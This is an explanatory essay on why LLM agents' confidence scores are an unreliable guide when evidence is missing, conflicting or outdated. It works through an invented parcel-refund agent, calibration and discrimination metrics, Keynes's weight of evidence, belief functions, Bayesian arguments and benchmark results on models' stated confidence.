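# Missing, conflicting and unstable evidence in AI decisions, and why a model's confidence is an unreliable guide

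## What is an AI agent uncertain about, and what does a confidence score claim?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as search, code or forms to look up records, change databases, make bookings and take other actions. It works in several steps, each building on what the earlier steps returned. Checking every step by hand would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so developers often want a confidence score and let the agent proceed alone when the score is high. A confidence score is any number offered as the probability that an answer or action is right. The study of these scores, called uncertainty quantification, developed around single questions with single answers. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most uncertainty quantification research on language models still has that form.

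Take an invented case. A customer of an online shop writes that a parcel never came and asks for the money back. The shop's agent has access to the carrier's delivery record, the warehouse log and the refund policy, and must approve or refuse. It approves, and reports 95% confidence. Any of these situations could lie behind the number:

- (a) The delivery record is absent. The carrier's system returned nothing and the agent went by the customer's message. This is missing evidence: the agent has not observed a fact that the decision needs.
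- (b) Two records disagree. The carrier logged the parcel as delivered on Monday, while the warehouse logged it as returned undelivered. This is conflicting evidence: the sources support incompatible answers.
- (c) The refund policy changed. At nine o'clock the agent read that customers have 30 days to claim. At ten the shop cut the period to 14 days, and at eleven the agent approved a claim made on day 20. This is unstable evidence: it was right when the agent observed it but may no longer hold when the agent acts.

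### How each kind of bad evidence arises

When a record is absent, an agent can mistake "no record of delivery" for "no delivery". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which presents a method for specifying how company agents should behave, gives similar examples: an agent assumes that a facility has zero capacity because its database timed out, or diagnoses "no outage" when it can't reach the monitoring data. Song proposes that the system tag each required piece of evidence as resolved, an empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), a lookup error, or stale. An empty match may still settle the question, depending on how much the source covers. A missing scan is good evidence that a parcel wasn't delivered if the carrier scans every parcel at the door, but very weak evidence if it scans only one in three. Song presents this as a design, with constructed examples and no controlled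 experiment.

Missing evidence is harder to spot when plenty of other material is present. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) examines agents that decide whether an event people have bet on took place. Some gave confident wrong answers because the evidence they received looked substantial but lacked the critical item. Requiring every agent to output yes or no made this worse. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, in which one component turns the titles, snippets and links from a web search into a clean intermediate result and the next component treats that result as complete. In the refund case, a summary such as "customer reports non-delivery, claim within policy" reads the same whether or not the carrier's system ever responded.

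A document can also conflict with the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can answer from its training alone. If most shops in the training text allowed 30 days and this shop's document says 14, the agent has two possible answers from a single record. *SEPM* (2026), a memory design for groups of cooperating agents, keeps disagreements visible by separately storing each item of evidence's value, source, source authority, time of observation and confidence. An item needs a confidence of at least 0.70 to count. But when two sources of equal authority contradict each other, the system requests a fresh observation instead of picking the one with the higher confidence. If a carrier record at 0.90 contradicted an equally authoritative warehouse record at 0.80, both would count and the question would stay open.

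Instability follows from how agents store what they have read. Oh and colleagues divide an agent's environment into a log of the exchanges so far, which the agent can read in full, and the state of the database, which it sees only through tool calls. When the agent fetches the refund policy, a copy enters the log, and that copy doesn't change if the shop later edits the original. Their formal model leaves out case (c). It assumes, as a simplification they acknowledge, that the database changes by a fixed rule that depends on its previous state and the agent's own exchanges, so no manager can revise the policy halfway through. According to Song, such revisions happen all the time in companies, where most of what changes an agent's behaviour, including revised policies, originates outside the team that runs it.

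### What the agent could still find out

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more or better evidence could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no evidence available now could reduce. For example, if a carrier keeps delivery records, uncertainty about whether it delivered a parcel is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether the next parcel will get lost is mostly aleatoric.

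The usual mathematical version uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certainty has zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard identity, in which total entropy equals the average entropy that remains under each hypothesis (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how far the hypotheses disagree (the epistemic part). Suppose the agent splits its belief evenly between "the carrier delivered it" and "the carrier lost it". Either hypothesis would settle the question, leaving no entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. Suppose instead that the agent is sure that this depot loses half its parcels at random. The total is again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The agent would report 50% in both cases. Lin and colleagues add that the identity is awkward to apply to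 language models, because a company deploys one trained model rather than a range of them. If that model is treated as the only hypothesis, the disagreement term is zero by construction, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance is counted as aleatoric.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) concludes that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the observations someone can collect. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young proves that this definition and the entropy measure can contradict each other. The proof uses a hidden fair coin. All the training examples come from a region where the labels are unrelated to the coin, while the question concerns another region, where the label is the result of the coin flip. No amount of training data lowers the uncertainty below one bit,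 yet a single observation from the other region removes it entirely. Similarly, a million old refund files can show how often parcels go astray but not whether a particular parcel did, which one query to the carrier might settle.

For an agent, that set of observations changes during the task. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. It adapts Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 argument about engineering models. An uncertainty counts as epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, then as aleatoric, and as epistemic again if the chatbot comes up with another question. On this view, the labels only show which uncertainties somebody intends to reduce. The paper also shows that researchers disagree about the definitions. When a learner has narrowed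 the possibilities to two completely opposed models, one school calls its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the models disagree, and another calls it nearly minimal because only two models are left.

They take this as a reason to look beyond the two-way split for agents, though they grant that the terms still convey an intention. For a decision such as the refund, the relative version is enough, since it classifies uncertainty by what this agent could still learn before it acts. The missing delivery record in case (a) is an epistemic gap if the carrier answers queries, and an aleatoric one if the carrier has deleted its logs. A third source, such as a photograph taken at the door, might settle case (b). In case (c), rereading the policy removes the doubt about today's rule but not about tomorrow's.

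More evidence can also make an agent less certain. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating classifiers, gives the example of a flat whose features make a sale look almost impossible. Adding that the flat is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability of a sale towards one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Similarly, the refund agent would have found no conflict if it had read only the carrier's record. A drop in confidence after a lookup can therefore be a sign that the lookup found useful evidence.

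### Factors that nobody listed

An agent is worse off than in any of the three cases when it lacks necessary evidence that nobody told it to check. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled the product and every buyer is entitled to a refund, whatever happened to the parcel. The shop set up its agent before the recall and never gave it the list of recalled goods. The agent finds that the carrier delivered the parcel and that the warehouse log agrees, rereads the policy, and refuses the refund with 95% confidence. Every item on its list of required evidence is present, consistent and current. Song's tags would not help, because they attach only to evidence that somebody has already declared necessary.

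Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, describe such gaps as unknown unknowns. Ordinary uncertainty estimates assume that the agent's picture of the task already includes every relevant unknown. When it doesn't, they write, the estimates "assign calibrated confidence to an incomplete or misspecified task frame". The paper argues this conceptually and surveys existing systems, but gives no figure for how often it happens. The problem is older than language models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that one can estimate the bias of a coin from repeated tosses and put an interval around it, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, or if a new rule makes "invalid" a possible result. The changed refund policy resembles the swapped coin, and the recall resembles the new result.

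### Where the number comes from

Developers have three common ways to get a confidence score:

- They can ask the model to write one out, such as "90%", which gives verbalised confidence.
- They can compute one from the probabilities that the model gives to its output tokens, the words and word fragments it produces, which gives logit-based confidence.
- They can run the same question several times and measure how far the sampled answers agree.

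All of these work from the text the model already has. If the shop changed its policy at ten, twenty samples drawn at eleven will still agree on the old policy, unless each run fetches the policy again. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that tools and changing environments add a component of uncertainty that "no amount of introspection on the model can estimate".

### Calibration and discrimination

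A confidence score can be good or bad on two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so 95% of the answers marked 95% should be right. It discriminates well if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever its average level.

Suppose the shop's agent answers twenty open questions about orders (a delivery date, an amount owed, the clause that applies) and gives each answer a confidence score of either 95% or 25%. The figures are invented.

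| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points too high |
| 25% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 15 points too low |
| Average 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | none |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weights it by the bin's share of the answers, and adds up the results. Here that gives ½ × |0.80 − 0.95| + ½ × |0.40 − 0.25| = 0.15. A score of zero is perfect, but the score depends on the bins. If the same twenty answers all go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 60% and the error drops to zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of several methods scores best.

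The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The eight right answers at 95% contribute 0.0025 each and the two wrong ones 0.9025 each. At 25%, the four right answers contribute 0.5625 each and the six wrong ones 0.0625 each. The sum is 4.45, and dividing by the twenty answers gives a score of 0.2225.

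For discrimination, researchers commonly use the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. In 48 of them the right answer has the higher score, in 40 the scores tie, and in 8 the order is reversed, so the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96, or about 0.71. A score with no information gets 0.50. (Real agents can be worse than the invented one: on simulated customer-service tasks, Oh and colleagues measured values between 0.47 and 0.69.)

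Another model gives the same answers but marks every one 60%, its average accuracy. The last row of the next table shows the original marks with 95% changed to 80% and 25% changed to 40%.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 25%, as stated | 0.15 | 0.2225 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors. If the shop lets the agent act alone whenever confidence exceeds one half, the agent acts on ten answers under the original marks, two of them wrong, and on all twenty under the constant score, eight of them wrong. With any cut-off above 60%, the constant score lets none through. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference because it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a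 term fixed by the overall accuracy. For the original marks, that is 0.0225 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.2225. For the constant score, the first two terms are zero, so the total is 0.24, which is worse than the original marks despite a much smaller calibration error.

A score of "95%" could also refer to one lookup, the decision to refund, or the whole task, and multiplying the scores for each step does not reliably give the score for the task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. A confidence of one half is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is one quarter. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

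Even a calibrated score for the right object describes a group of cases, not each case in it. Suppose an agent gives 100 refund decisions a confidence score of 95% each. In 90 of them the file is complete, and 89 decisions are right. In the other 10 the delivery record is missing, and 6 are right. The score is exactly calibrated because 95 of the 100 decisions are right, but its AUROC within this group is 0.50 because every decision has the same score. A customer whose delivery record is missing has only a 60% chance of a correct decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not how reliable the test is on average.

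## Can one number show how much evidence there is and how far it disagrees?

A calibrated probability does not necessarily show how much evidence supports it. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, illustrated this with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with no reason to expect more of either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but someone drawing from the first urn knows much more about its contents.

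### Balance and weight

Keynes held that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. He called the total amount of relevant evidence "weight". In the refund case, a second carrier scan that confirms delivery makes a lost parcel less probable, and a warehouse log that contradicts the carrier makes it more probable. Both add weight, so a file full of contradictions can have more weight than a file with one clear record.

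Keynes denied that more weight makes a conclusion more likely to be right. For him, a probability is the degree to which particular evidence supports a conclusion. If a little evidence supports a claim to 70% and fuller evidence supports it to 80%, both figures are correct for the evidence they are based on. Weight also differs from a margin of error, because both can increase together. Suppose a customer expects a parcel around Wednesday, then learns that it is on one of two lorries, one due on Monday and the other on Saturday. She now has more evidence but a wider range of likely days.

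Weight is also hard to measure. Keynes thought we could compare weights only in some cases, most clearly when two arguments share a conclusion and one has all the evidence of the other and more. A file with the carrier record and the warehouse log outweighs the same file without the log, but there may be no way to rank a file with only the carrier record against one with only a photograph of the doorstep. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that philosophers still have no accepted formal measure of weight, and defends one based on how imprecise a probability is. He applies it to Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence", in which the probability of heads is 50% before anyone tosses a coin and still 50% after a million tosses, half of them heads, so the probability alone doesn't reflect the evidence gained from the tosses.

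### Counting the observations

Subjective logic, a system that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang devised for reasoning with incomplete evidence, reports the amount of evidence separately. In its simplest form, an agent has r observations that support a claim and s that oppose it, and divides its belief into three shares:

- r/(r+s+2) for the claim
- s/(r+s+2) against it
- 2/(r+s+2) uncommitted

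The 2 is a convention that sets how fast the uncommitted share shrinks as evidence accumulates. Splitting that share equally between the two sides gives the probability, (r+1)/(r+s+2).

Suppose the shop has investigated past claims of non-delivery for three carriers. Each claim that proved genuine counts as evidence for the next one, and each that proved false counts as evidence against it.

| Carrier | Genuine | False | Probability that the next claim is genuine | Uncommitted share | Probability after one more false claim |
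|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| C | 79 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

An agent that reported only the probability would give 80% for all three carriers, but one more false claim would lower carrier A's probability by 13 points and carrier C's by less than one. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes the same pattern for bell-shaped distributions, where a given signal moves the average further when the starting belief is more spread out.

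The formula for the probability is Laplace's Law of Succession, which is much older than subjective logic. One of Keynes's complaints about it was that it produces exact figures out of ignorance. With no observations, it gives 50%, the same as for 500 genuine and 500 false claims. The uncommitted share is 100% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Together, the probability and the uncommitted share determine both counts, but neither does so alone.

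The model works only if the observations are independent, equally reliable and drawn from the same process. Three web pages that copy one press release amount to one observation, but an agent that counts pages would enter three. Old observations also count as much as new ones. If carrier C replaced all its drivers last week, its uncommitted share would still be 2%. The share therefore measures missing evidence but doesn't reflect unstable evidence unless somebody discounts the old counts.

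### Evidence that cancels out

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, measure disagreement directly. Their method examines a trained classifier, which predicts yes or no from a list of features. It works on the classifier's score in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. The method splits the distance between the score and the decision threshold into a positive or negative contribution from each feature, and then calculates five quantities:

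- Support, S⁺, is the sum of the contributions towards yes.
- Opposition, S⁻, is the total size of the contributions towards no.
- Net evidence is N = S⁺ − S⁻.
- Evidence mass is M = S⁺ + S⁻.
- Conflict is C = 2 × min(S⁺, S⁻) / M, which is 0 when everything points one way and 1 when the two sides are equal.

Net evidence and mass are close to Keynes's difference and sum. Net evidence doesn't determine conflict. The larger side exceeds the smaller by |N|, so M = |N| + 2 × min(S⁺, S⁻), and dividing by M gives C = 1 − |N|/M. For any nonzero net evidence n and any mass m of at least |n|, support of (m + n)/2 and opposition of (m − n)/2 are never negative, differ by n and add up to m. Conflict is then 1 − |n|/m, which is 0 when m equals |n| and approaches 1 as m grows, so the same net evidence is compatible with every level of conflict below 1.

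In a logistic classifier, confidence depends only on the size of the net evidence. Opoku and Banahene conclude that confidence determines how far the evidence disagrees if and only if it also determines how much evidence there is.

Suppose two refund files are judged against a threshold of 50%. The first has support of 2 and no opposition. The second has support of 10 and opposition of 8, which gives a conflict score of 0.89. Net evidence is 2 in both, so confidence is 88% in both. If a fifth of the support in each file turns out to be spurious, support in the first falls to 1.6 and confidence falls to 83%. In the second, support falls to 8, equal to the opposition, and confidence falls to 50%.

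This example depends on errors being proportional to the amount of evidence. Opoku and Banahene define a flip margin, the amount of evidence that has to move from the winning side to the losing side to bring the net to zero. It equals |N|/2, or M(1 − C)/2. Their main message, "High conflict means low evidence margin", is true if the mass is held constant. Files with equal confidence have equal margins, and both refund files have a margin of 1. The second file is more fragile if the agent has trusted a whole class of records too much, because that error grows with the amount of evidence. An error of fixed size, such as one wrong entry worth half a unit, affects both files equally.

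The conflict score also depends on how an analyst groups the evidence. If the contributions of 10 and −8 came from two closely related features and the analyst grouped them, the group would contribute 2 with no opposition. The score would fall from 0.89 to zero, but the prediction would stay the same. Opoku and Banahene recommend grouping strongly related features and acknowledge that different ways of attributing evidence produce different scores.

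### Does conflict predict errors?

The proof does not show whether conflict is related to mistakes. A second theorem shows that adding conflict improves the best possible prediction of errors, measured by squared error, exactly when the error rate varies with conflict among cases that are alike in confidence and in anything else the reviewer already knows. A simulation with 50 runs of 6,000 cases was consistent with this. When the simulated confidence determined the mass, adding conflict did not improve the prediction of errors. When mass varied and errors depended on conflict, adding conflict raised the AUROC for predicting errors by 0.022.

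Opoku and Banahene then ran tests on real data. Within the more confident half of a classifier's predictions, they compared the quarter with the least conflict to the quarter with the most, over 25 or 50 random splits of each data set. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test on the same data sets. It shows how much the AUROC for predicting errors changed when they added conflict to a predictor that already used confidence and a measure of how evenly the features contributed.

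| Data set | Error rate, low conflict | Error rate, high conflict | Splits where high conflict was worse | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5.0% | 17.7% | 100% | +0.035 |
| Heart disease | 1.0% | 14.3% | 86% | +0.001 |
| Blood donation | 16.2% | 24.4% | 88% | −0.011 |
| German credit | 12.5% | 16.0% | 56% | +0.030 |
| Bank marketing | 17.6% | 0.7% | 0% | +0.069 |
| Credit-card default | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0% | +0.091 |

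In the three health data sets, more conflict went with more errors, as expected. But once confidence was accounted for, conflict added little on two of them, and the gain for diabetes could be chance (p = 0.07). Conflict added most on the two data sets where more conflict went with fewer errors. Among confident predictions about bank marketing, those with low conflict were wrong about 25 times as often as those with high conflict. An agent that sent high-conflict cases to a person and accepted the rest would have made things worse on that data set.

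Results were also mixed on ten further data sets. Conflict usually improved the prediction of errors, by as much as 0.144 on telescope readings, but low confidence was still the best single warning sign on eight of the ten. Before anyone uses conflict to choose cases for review, Opoku and Banahene want a check on separate data that errors become more common as conflict rises. Only the telescope and electricity price data sets passed this check in every split. On the telescope data, removing the 30% of confident predictions with the most conflict cut the error rate among the rest from about 12.4% to 6.6%. On income data, removing high-conflict cases raised the error rate.

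Their tentative explanation for the reversals is that the classifier had a coherent but wrong account of the case. The refund agent could easily have one too. If the carrier's system returns nothing and the agent has only the customer's message, conflict is zero because nothing contradicts that message. The earlier recalled-product example would also show no conflict, because every record the agent read agreed.

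Another reason for caution is that low conflict can mean either that the evidence agrees or that there is hardly any of it. If each past claim in the carrier table counts as one unit of evidence, conflict is 0 for carrier A, 0.25 for B and 0.39 for C. The 80% for C has the most evidence behind it and also the most conflict, because a large sample from a mixed process includes plenty of both outcomes.

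All these tests used tables of features. Opoku and Banahene propose applying the score to passages that a language model retrieves, but have not tested this. They also report a "stability" score, which measures whether contributions keep their sign when someone retrains the model or slightly alters the data, but doesn't detect that a policy changed at ten o'clock.

### Discarding the conflict

The older theory of belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, calculates the conflict between sources and then discards it. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) describes the theory as a generalisation of probability. Some of the belief based on a source can be assigned to a set of answers without being divided among them. In the refund case, suppose the carrier's log gives 0.9 to "delivered", with 0.1 uncommitted between "delivered" and "returned". The warehouse log gives 0.8 to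 "returned", with 0.2 uncommitted.

Dempster's rule multiplies each share from one source by each share from the other, and assigns the product to whatever answers the two shares have in common:

| | Warehouse: returned, 0.8 | Warehouse: uncommitted, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier: delivered, 0.9 | contradiction, 0.72 | delivered, 0.18 |
| Carrier: uncommitted, 0.1 | returned, 0.08 | uncommitted, 0.02 |

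The rule then removes the contradiction and divides the other three products by their total, 0.28. This gives 64% for "delivered", 29% for "returned" and 7% uncommitted. The result doesn't show that 72% of the combined belief was contradictory.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an extreme example of this. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 comes from pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other. The rule discards that 0.9999 and divides 0.0001 by itself, which gives 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain.

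Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. By assigning zero, the first doctor ruled out concussion and the second ruled out meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour remains, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. The defenders say that anyone who doesn't fully trust the doctors should adjust for this before combining their opinions. For example, someone who trusts each doctor at 90% would move a tenth of each doctor's belief to "uncommitted". The rule then gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% uncommitted, which looks sensible.

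This answers the charge that the rule is incoherent, but it requires someone to judge beforehand how reliable each source is. In practice, the huge contradiction is often the first sign that a source is unreliable, and the rule deletes it from the result. Philippe Smets's version of the theory keeps it as a separate number.

Some researchers now build belief functions into neural networks. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, compared several types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The entropy of their predictions was closely linked to confidence. Non-specificity, which measures how far belief rests on sets of answers rather than single ones, had almost no correlation with confidence. Non-specificity therefore provides information that confidence lacks, but these correlations don't show whether that information predicts errors.

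### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, object that none of this requires a new kind of number. Pearl (2013) argues this with two coins in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a 1987 paper that went online in 2013. One coin is ordinary. The other, from a gambler's basement, has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50% for both coins. Pearl measures confidence in that 50% by how far it would move if one learned which possibility was true. The standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points for the gambler's coin and almost zero for the ordinary one. This spread can be calculated from the same probability model that produced the 50%.

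Pearl adds that belief functions can miss such doubts. A defective machine might make 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. Because these proportions are exact, Dempster–Shafer theory puts no interval around the 50% chance of heads. But if a coin's first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on its next toss rises to 99%. If that next toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the chance returns to 50% and further tosses won't change it. Ordinary probability calculations account for all these changes.

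Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, reaches a similar conclusion by showing that a single joint distribution can always replace probabilities of probabilities. For the gambler's coin, that distribution covers the type of coin and the result of the toss. Adding up over the types gives 50%, and someone betting on the next toss can use only that figure. The same holds for a refund the agent must decide now. Suppose approving a genuine claim is worth £30 to the shop, approving a false one costs £70, and refusing is worth nothing. If the claim has an 80% chance of being genuine, approval is worth 0.8 × £30 − 0.2 × £70 = £10 on average. This applies to carriers A, B and C, whether the 80% comes from three past claims or ninety-eight.

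Weight becomes important when the decision can wait. Suppose the shop could investigate one more old claim before deciding. If the claim turned out to be false, the probability for carrier A would fall to 67%, where approval loses £3.33 on average and the shop should refuse. There is a 20% chance of this, so the investigation is worth 0.2 × £3.33, or about 67p. For carrier C, a false claim would only lower the probability to 79%, and the shop would approve anyway, so the investigation is worth nothing. If a check costs less than 67p, the shop should therefore make it for carrier A but not for carrier C, even though both start with the same probability and pay-offs.

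*A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013), another paper from 1987, works through a larger example. A man can bet $5,000 at even odds on a football team that he gives a 53% chance of winning, so the bet is worth $300 on average. The 53% averages over whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry, and whether the players get a bonus. In the worst combination, which has a 14% probability, the team's chance of winning is 40% and the bet loses $1,000 on average. If he can wait until just before kick-off to learn these facts, and skip the bet if the worst combination occurs, the delay is worth 0.14 × $1,000 = $140. Heckerman and Jimison recommend further work on an estimate whenever the expected value of that work exceeds its cost.

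Pearl quotes a medical case in which the decision changes although the probability doesn't. A patient arrives at a clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A doctor may reasonably refuse to order an endoscopy at first, ask a series of questions, arrive at 10% again, and then order it because further questions wouldn't change the figure much. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor has no better grounds for the 10% than before but can't learn any more, so for a Bayesian the remaining ignorance is no longer a reason to wait.

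Keynes was less sure that a forced choice should ignore weight. He recognised that when we know little but can learn more, learning more is often the best action, though he found no principle for when to stop. He also suspected that thin evidence should count against an option even if nobody can add to it, and he leaned towards choosing the option whose results we know most about. He called the question "highly perplexing" and doubted that any formula would settle it. He returned to the idea in *The General Theory*, his 1936 book on economics. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts, he advised against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain", and explained in a footnote that he didn't mean "very improbable".

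A modern version of his suspicion concerns an agent that doubts its own probability model. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) notes that standard expected-utility models leave out how much confidence the agent has in its probabilities, and gives a cautious alternative. The agent works out an option's expected utility under other probability distributions, and adds a penalty to each result that grows with the distribution's distance from its own. The lowest total is the option's value. A parameter γ scales the penalty, and a higher γ means more trust in the model. With the refund pay-offs and a probability of 80%, approval is worth the usual £10 when trust is very strong, but only about 46p at γ = 100. At γ = 50 it is a loss of about £11, so the agent should refuse. Doubt about the model can therefore change even a decision that can't wait.

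Somebody still has to choose γ, and the formula doesn't tie it to the state of the records. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises this problem for second-level numbers generally. A small error in a probability of probabilities can change a decision, just as a small error in an ordinary probability can, and it is odd to doubt the ordinary probability while being certain of the second-level one.

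The Bayesian reply works as a defence of complete probability models. Someone who has Pearl's model of the gambler's coin can work out how far the 50% might move and whether to ask for another toss. But an agent that reports "80%" usually doesn't include such a model, so the shop can't tell carrier A from carrier C. Even a complete model assigns no value to looking for a possibility that nobody included in it, such as the recall.

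## How accurate is the confidence that models state in words?

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works even when a developer can't see the model's token probabilities, and it takes only one response. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated confidence, asks for an answer and a probability together. Its instructions define 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) first asks for the answer alone, then for the probability that it is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asks for a probability for every option and rescales the probabilities if they don't add up to 1.

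A model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, however the request is worded. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the question, the answer and the request, and then selects one. A model might write "95%" after giving that figure a 60% probability and "90%" a 30% probability, but the reader sees only the "95%". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people talk about confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right. This is a reason to doubt the stated number, but it can still be accurate, so its accuracy has to be measured.

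Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that models could state reasonably calibrated confidence in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues studied models that had been through preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards responses that people rate highly. The confidence these models stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high when the request was simple. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues also found frequent overconfidence, but more capable models were better calibrated.

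### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

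The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%.

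Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they did much better on LifeEval. The probabilities they stated averaged 53.5%, against an actual 54.2%, while the other six models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Michael and colleagues also calculated a slope for how quickly overconfidence grew as questions became harder. At a slope of 0, confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and at 1 it hardly falls. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of almost exactly 1.

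The study probably overstates the models' confidence slightly because of the data it excluded. The researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe".

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench tests later models, up to early 2026. Its 200 private questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know unless they had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered them once.

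The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. Those five are not necessarily badly calibrated, because part of the Brier score depends only on overall accuracy, and that part is largest when accuracy is 50%. The perfectly calibrated 60% in the earlier example scores 0.24, which is also worse than the random guesser.

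A fairer comparison is with the score each model would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. The last column of the table gives this score for some of the models, calculated from the published accuracies. If a model's actual score is lower, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to outweigh the miscalibration.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
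|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

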